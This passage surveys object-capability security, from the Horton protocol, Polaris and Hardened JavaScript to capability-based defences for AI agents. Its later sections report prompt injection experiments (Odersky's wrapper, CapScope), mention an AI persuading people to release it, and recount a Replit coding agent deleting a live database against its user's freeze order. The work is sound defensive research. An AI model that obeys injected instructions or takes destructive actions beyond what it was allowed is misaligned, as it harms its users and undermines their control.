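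Cassie also depends on her calculators starting with only the references she gives them. If she meets Bob when he is already running, she can lend him access and later revoke it, but she can't remove the references he already has. Miller and Shapiro say that doing so "would violate Bob's security". She can instead require Bob to participate through a new program. Bob sends a factory, and Cassie uses it to make a program that represents him and has only the references she allows. The owner of a whole computer can impose a rule on everyone, but has to do it when setting up the system and when each new user joins.

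Auditing is harder. In 1984 Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert wanted a security officer investigating an incident to be able to list everyone with access to the affected object. If the object is Carol, the list includes Alice and the caretaker but not Bob, who reaches Carol only through the caretaker. Miller and Shapiro point out that Alice has made the list incomplete by following good security practice. They treat this as a flaw in lists of permissions, and an ACL has a similar gap, since it doesn't show whom Alice reads a file aloud to. But the officer still needs to know who has access. Following every reference would list everyone who might have it, including many who don't, and shortening that list requires understanding the code of each program in between.

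### Horton and the question of blame

After an incident, people also want to know who was responsible. An ACL system can record the user account behind each action, but a capability works for whoever holds it. Wallach and colleagues suggested that a capability could store the name of its original recipient and record that name at each use. They added that the record would be wrong if the holder leaked the capability.

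In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledged that nobody had yet refuted this criticism of capabilities. They argued that users need two kinds of protection. One limits the damage a program can do, and the other identifies whoever keeps causing damage, so that others can cut them off. A wiki uses both. It keeps old versions of a page where vandals can't alter them, so that editors can repair the damage, and it blocks the vandals.

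Their solution, a protocol called Horton, places extra objects between the parties. Here Alice, Bob and Carol are people or organisations that each run their own programs. A message from Alice's program to Bob's goes through a proxy on her side and a stub on his. The proxy records that Bob is responsible for the service, and the stub records that Alice is responsible for the request. If Bob no longer wants requests from Alice, he shuts off the stubs marked with her name.

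The difficult part is what happens when Alice gives Bob access to something of Carol's, such as a wiki page. If Alice passed on her own connection, Carol would blame her for everything Bob did. Horton creates a new connection instead:

1. Alice's proxy asks Carol to make a stub for Bob.
2. Carol makes a stub marked "Bob" and returns a sealed package that lets him claim it.
3. Alice forwards the package to Bob.
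4. Bob opens it, claims the stub and makes a proxy marked "Carol", which he uses to reach the page.

The package has to be sealed because Alice could otherwise use the new stub herself and have Carol blame Bob. An ordinary seal that only Bob can open isn't enough, since Alice could seal up a fake stub and tell him it came from Carol. So the package contains only a way to ask for the stub. Bob uses it to send back a box that only Carol can open, containing what she needs to deliver the stub to him.

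Alice can skip this procedure and share her own connection with Bob, but then Carol will hold her responsible for what he does. Horton assigns responsibility for a leaked capability to whoever leaked it, without identifying who used it. Carol must also decide for herself whether "Bob" is another name for Alice. The paper explains how parties can build new secure connections from those they have, but not how they make their first one. Within these limits, Miller and colleagues show that a capability system can keep useful records of responsibility, and they implemented the protocol in Java and E.

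### Checking the patterns by machine

In *Analysing the Security Properties of Object-Capability Patterns* (2010), Murray tested whether programs like these do what their designers intend. He described each pattern in CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. He modelled the trusted objects exactly and let all other objects do anything that the object-capability model permits. A program called FDR then checked whether any sequence of messages could break the intended rule. He ran these checks on small systems and used further mathematics to extend the results to systems of any size.

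FDR found flaws that are hard to spot by reading the code. They occur when an object receives a second message before it has finished handling the first, either because two programs call it at once or because a program it has called calls it back. Murray believed nobody had detected such flaws automatically in object-capability patterns before. He looked for them in stamps, like the one Cassie checks on a factory, and seals, like those in Horton.

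He also found that a revocable membrane's guarantees differ slightly depending on whether the system runs one thing at a time or several at once. This is probably because, if several programs are running, a message may already be on its way through the membrane when Alice revokes access.

The most awkward result for Miller's argument comes from Murray, who analyzed an implementation of the data diode, found covert channels in the pattern, and repaired it. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels, so the result doesn't contradict their paper. But Murray found these channels even though he had assumed that objects could influence each other directly only by sending messages. His result doesn't support Boebert's claim of impossibility, since a corrected diode can pass the test, but it shows that a very short program can fail to enforce the policy it was written for.

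Miller and Shapiro expected that security-enforcing programs would often be simple enough to analyse. Murray's successful checks support this for particular patterns. But he also proved that when a system's behaviour isn't fully determined by its inputs, FDR cannot precisely test even some simple questions about what one object can cause another to do. These are questions about authority, which Miller wants security analysis to answer.

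## The model in working systems, from desktop software to AI agents

Murray checked patterns made of a few objects each. In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble reviewed a much larger program, a web browser written in E called the DarpaBrowser. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the review. Miller credits Marc Stiegler with creating the browser and CapDesk, a desktop also written in E.

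A browser's renderer turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, so it has to process whatever strangers send. In an ordinary browser at the time, an attacker who took over the renderer could use all of the user's authority. The DarpaBrowser's design confined the renderer, so even a hostile one could do little harm.

Wagner and Tribble judged the experiment a success because E made it easier to build boundaries between mutually untrusted programs. In a conclusion quoted on Miller's project site, ERights, they called the exercise "at or beyond the state of the art in security". But they said many questions remained open, and they did not certify the browser as secure. Tribble had helped write E, so the review was not fully independent.

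### How choosing a file grants access to it

CapDesk doesn't let a word processor open any document until the user chooses one. Polaris, a package for Windows XP from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, used the same method:

1. The user clicks "Open" in the word processor.
2. Polaris blocks the program's own file dialog and shows one that belongs to the powerbox, a trusted program with access to all of the user's files.
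3. The user picks `letter.doc`.
4. The powerbox makes `letter.doc` available to the word processor, which still can't reach any other document.

The user sees an ordinary file dialog and answers no security questions. The powerbox turns the user's choice into access to that one file, as the shell does for `cat`.

This method is safe only if users know which program they are choosing a file for. Otherwise, a malicious spreadsheet could open a file dialog over the word processor's window and receive a file meant for the word processor. Polaris therefore showed the user's chosen name for each program in the title bar of all that program's windows, including dialogs.

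### Polaris

Stiegler, Alan Karp, Ka-Ping Yee and Miller built Polaris without changing Windows or the programs that ran on it. Windows XP controlled access through user accounts and access-control lists (ACLs), so Polaris ran each protected program in a separate account with very few rights. Polaris gave the program permanent access to the files it always needed, such as its fonts.

When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris copied it to a folder that the restricted account could use, and started Excel in that account. A small program called a synchronizer copied any changes back to the original. Excel therefore had the authority to change the original but not the permission, much as Bob can affect Carol through a caretaker. If the computer crashed, the synchronizer stopped, and Excel had no leftover rights that someone had to revoke.

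The developers started a trial of Polaris in June 2005 with 15 people at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, 10 elsewhere in the company and some outside it. One executive used Polaris for several days before they told him it was installed. Several users ran into viruses, and the damage they reported stayed inside the restricted accounts. These reports are encouraging, but the developers ran the trial themselves and didn't compare its users with a similar group without Polaris.

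The 2006 test version did not limit network access, so a virus could send the open document to a competitor. Many games and the encryption program PGP would not run under it, and it had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets.

Windows also let any program send commands to another program's windows, so a virus in a restricted account could act through a program with more rights. The developers found a way to block this, but the fix also stopped users from copying and pasting text until they added a workaround. The 2005 blog post *Cool Tech At RSA* called Polaris "very simple, easy" and directed readers to a discussion of attacks on its isolation. The blogger hoped to see it on the market, but in 2006 Hewlett-Packard had no plans to sell it.

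Polaris gives some support to Jerry Leichter's case for extended ACLs. Its developers got part of the benefit of capabilities by adding programs to an ACL system, but they also had to copy files back and forth and work around Windows.

### From Caja to Hardened JavaScript

Miller next tried to bring object capabilities to JavaScript, the language of web pages. A page often combines scripts from several companies, and by default they can all read and change it.

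*Google Caja*, an account by one of Miller's collaborators at Google, describes the kind of problem that led to the work. Suppose a user drags a bakery's icon onto a map of the neighbourhood. The user might want the map to show the bakery, or the bakery to search the map for nearby businesses that interest the user and make competing offers. If an ACL protects each object, it's unclear which list to change and whose name to add. With object capabilities, the drag passes a reference from one object to the other, and neither needs a list.

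Caja translated ordinary JavaScript into a restricted form before running it. Google used it for a time to contain users' scripts in Google Apps Script, a tool for automating its office software. The Caja team also used it to embed programs safely in Google Wave, a messaging and document service, but Google cancelled Wave two days after their demonstration.

The abstract for the 2010 QCon talk *From E to ECMAScript and Back Again* calls JavaScript "one of the leakiest languages ever". It also says that the Caja team was surprised to find E-like security in a simple subset of the language. Miller worked with the JavaScript standards committee to make such security easier to achieve, and one result was `Object.freeze`, which stops any code from changing an object's properties.

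Hardened JavaScript, the successor to Caja, freezes the language's built-in objects before untrusted code runs, so no script can alter them for the others. In ordinary JavaScript, all arrays on a page get their methods from one shared object. A hostile script can replace the method that adds an item to an array, and then see what every other script adds. Miller says a language must forbid this kind of shared mutable state.

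It also removes ambient authority. Untrusted code runs in a compartment with its own global names. The compartment includes ordinary tools such as arrays and arithmetic, but the code can't reach the network, files or web page unless the compartment's creator supplies a reference. By default the code can't read the clock either, which makes it harder for the code to pick up signals sent through timing.

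The main drawback is incompatibility with existing code. Libraries that add features to the built-in objects stop working. Some harmless code fails too, because JavaScript can reject an attempt to give an object its own version of a frozen method. Developers then have to patch the library or relax the rules for it. They also have to decide what each third-party package may use, and a large application can include hundreds of packages.

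Agoric, where Miller is chief scientist, funds work on Hardened JavaScript and uses it for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer assets. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask has used it to restrict the packages in its software. A malicious package in either system could steal money directly, so the developers of both have an unusually strong reason to accept the drawbacks of Hardened JavaScript.

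### Why adoption has been slow

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann argue that most of the techniques needed for secure computers, including capabilities, date from the 1960s and 1970s. They attribute the slow spread of capabilities to a multi-trillion-dollar stock of software built on insecure foundations, which nobody can afford to rebuild from scratch.

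Individual companies also have little reason to go first. A small company is more likely to fail from lack of demand than from an attack. If it follows the same practices as everyone else, attackers will usually prefer larger targets. By the time it has grown into a target, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing their cause. Peterson and colleagues say that a security mechanism is very unlikely to be widely adopted if it reduces performance by even 3%. They don't expect a disaster to change this, because after a major breach organisations tend to spend more on the methods they already know.

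They propose a "genetic takeover", a term from biology, in which the new system grows inside the old one and works alongside it until people no longer need the old one. Personal computers displaced mainframes this way. Peterson and colleagues list several security projects that were attempting the same thing, including CHERI, which builds capabilities into computer processors, and Miller's work on JavaScript. None had been widely adopted by 2017.

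They had more hope for cryptocurrencies, where attackers can take money at once and victims often can't recover it, so insecure systems fail early. The users of Hardened JavaScript fit this prediction. But Peterson and colleagues also describe the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network. Thieves used a bug in the fund's own code to take about $60 million worth of currency, although the network worked as designed.

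The installed base explains much, but not all, of the model's limited adoption. Polaris ran on existing systems and required little of its users, yet it didn't become a product. Its developers also faced many small incompatibilities, and anyone trying to replace existing systems gradually will have to deal with similar ones.

### Advanced AI and cyberattack

Peterson and colleagues connect the adoption problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. They argue that a world safe against AGI must already be safe against cyberattack. Even if the first developers contain their system perfectly, knowledge of how to build an AGI will spread, and somebody will release another. That system will be able to find weaknesses in other computers and invent attacks on them. The only limits on it will be the rules that those computers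 enforce, and an insecure computer can't enforce rules reliably.

This is a good argument that secure computers are necessary, but it is harder to establish that they would be enough. Peterson and colleagues point out that a formal proof of security doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Such a proof still has to be correct, and its assumptions have to hold. Their main example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and had withstood a professional test attack.

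However, the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and Peterson and colleagues think it likely that some manufacturers have had to install backdoors. An AI could also persuade a person to let it out, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned. They can't rule this out but find "this degree of human gullibility" implausible, and they suggest experiments to measure it. This is the weakest part of their case, because a proof about software can't protect against a person who has the authority to release the AI and decides to use it.

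Their most urgent recommendation is capability-based upgrades to the electric grid's software. For AI, they prefer many systems that check one another to a single system with carefully chosen goals.

### Capabilities for AI agents

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, such as file editors and email. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a comment in a program, and the agent follows them, becoming a confused deputy. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common software for building agents makes this worse, because by default it treats giving an agent a tool as permission to use it.

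*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published at a conference as *Securing Agents With Tracked Capabilities*, applies the object-capability model quite directly. Its agent writes short programs in a restricted form of the programming language Scala instead of calling tools itself. A compiler checks each program before it runs, tracking which capabilities each piece of code can use.

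Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only with code that uses no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)
    // accepted

secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })
    // rejected, because it uses "file"
```

The result stays in the wrapper. If the agent prints it, the user sees the real text but the agent sees only asterisks. The agent can also have a separate, trusted language model summarise a secret document, and that summary stays wrapped too. Odersky and colleagues depart from the classical model by allowing global capabilities, which any code can name. They argue that this is safe because the compiler records every use.

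They tested two language models on a software project that contained passwords and other secrets. Each model did 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections (120 trials) and received 11 direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

The perfect score mostly confirms that the compiler worked, since its rules are meant to make such leaks impossible whatever the model does. The benefit also depended on the model. Without the wrapper, none of the 120 injections worked on Sonnet, and its only two leaks came when the user pretended to have a good reason for the request. On a broader set of injection tests covering banking, travel and office work, the system blocked all but one attack.

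Writing restricted programs did little harm to the agents' ordinary work. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tools. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% instead of 43.3%. Odersky and colleagues don't try to stop leaks through timing, and the compiler can't check what an outside program does once the agent starts it.

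In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested a different design, CapScope, at Peking University. It divides a repair job among several AI agents. One coordinates the work, a second runs the program's tests, a third edits the code and a fourth checks the repair. The agent that runs the tests has no right to edit the code, so an injection in the test results can't make it change the program.

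Before any agent reads the project, CapScope uses a language model to predict what access the job will need, based on the user's request and the file names. It fixes that access as the upper limit and gives each agent a part of it. It then checks every action against the rights of the agent that attempted it.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small repair jobs, with 75 runs of each:

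| Arrangement | Injected attacks that succeeded | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the job, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions was a weak comparison because it blocked familiar dangers such as access to password files, while the injected instructions were to make ordinary-looking changes inside the project. The shared policy is a fairer comparison, and CapScope still cut successful attacks from 33 to 3. The language model attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but it usually lacked the rights to do what the attacker wanted.

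Tasks took more than twice as long with CapScope as with no restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had blocked. Bouras and colleagues used one language model and small Python programs, so the numbers could be quite different on larger jobs.

They also say that CapScope is not an object-capability system. Its agents refer to files by name, and a separate table determines which ones they may use. The experiment is therefore good evidence for least authority, but it doesn't test Miller's claim that a reference should both identify a file and grant access to it.

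CapScope relies on predicting a program's needs before it starts, which Miller considers unworkable. In two of the seven failed repairs, the prediction left out the right to edit the code. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such attacks to rights broader than the work required, or to injected text that influenced which rights an agent received.

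### When the task needs dangerous authority

An agent can also do harm without any attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was using it to build an application. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent had the right to delete the data, so a check of its rights alone would not have stopped it. Critics can fairly say that capabilities control what an agent is able to do but provide no check on what it is trying to do.

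The reply is that the agent had more authority than its task needed. An agent building an application can work on a test copy of the database, and during a freeze on changes it doesn't need to write to the live one. Replit's response followed this reasoning. Its chief executive said such a deletion should never be possible, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

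This reply fails when the task itself requires the dangerous right. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from its live database, so the agent must be able to delete records. A forwarding object, similar to a caretaker, could limit the agent to one table and a hundred deletions and keep copies of the deleted records, which would make a mistake smaller and easier to reverse. But the forwarding object can't determine whether two records with the same name are duplicates or belong to two different people.

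Harm can also come from a combination of rights that are each reasonable. CapScope doesn't stop an agent from copying a private file that it may read into another file that it may write. Odersky's wrapper prevents this only for data that somebody has marked as secret. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that the two main gaps in current designs were limits on the combined effect of an agent's actions and enforcement of rules at the moment an agent uses a tool.

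Miller had accepted a version of this point by 2017. He, Peterson and Duettmann treat least authority as one of six ways to keep an agent's decisions in line with the interests of whoever gave it the task. The other five are choosing the agent carefully, inspecting how it works, explaining the request clearly, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the results. They warn that limiting what an agent can do doesn't by itself cover cases such as an agent that benefits from misbehaving. In the duplicate customers example, the company would still need to test the agent's judgement beforehand or have someone review the deletions before they become permanent.
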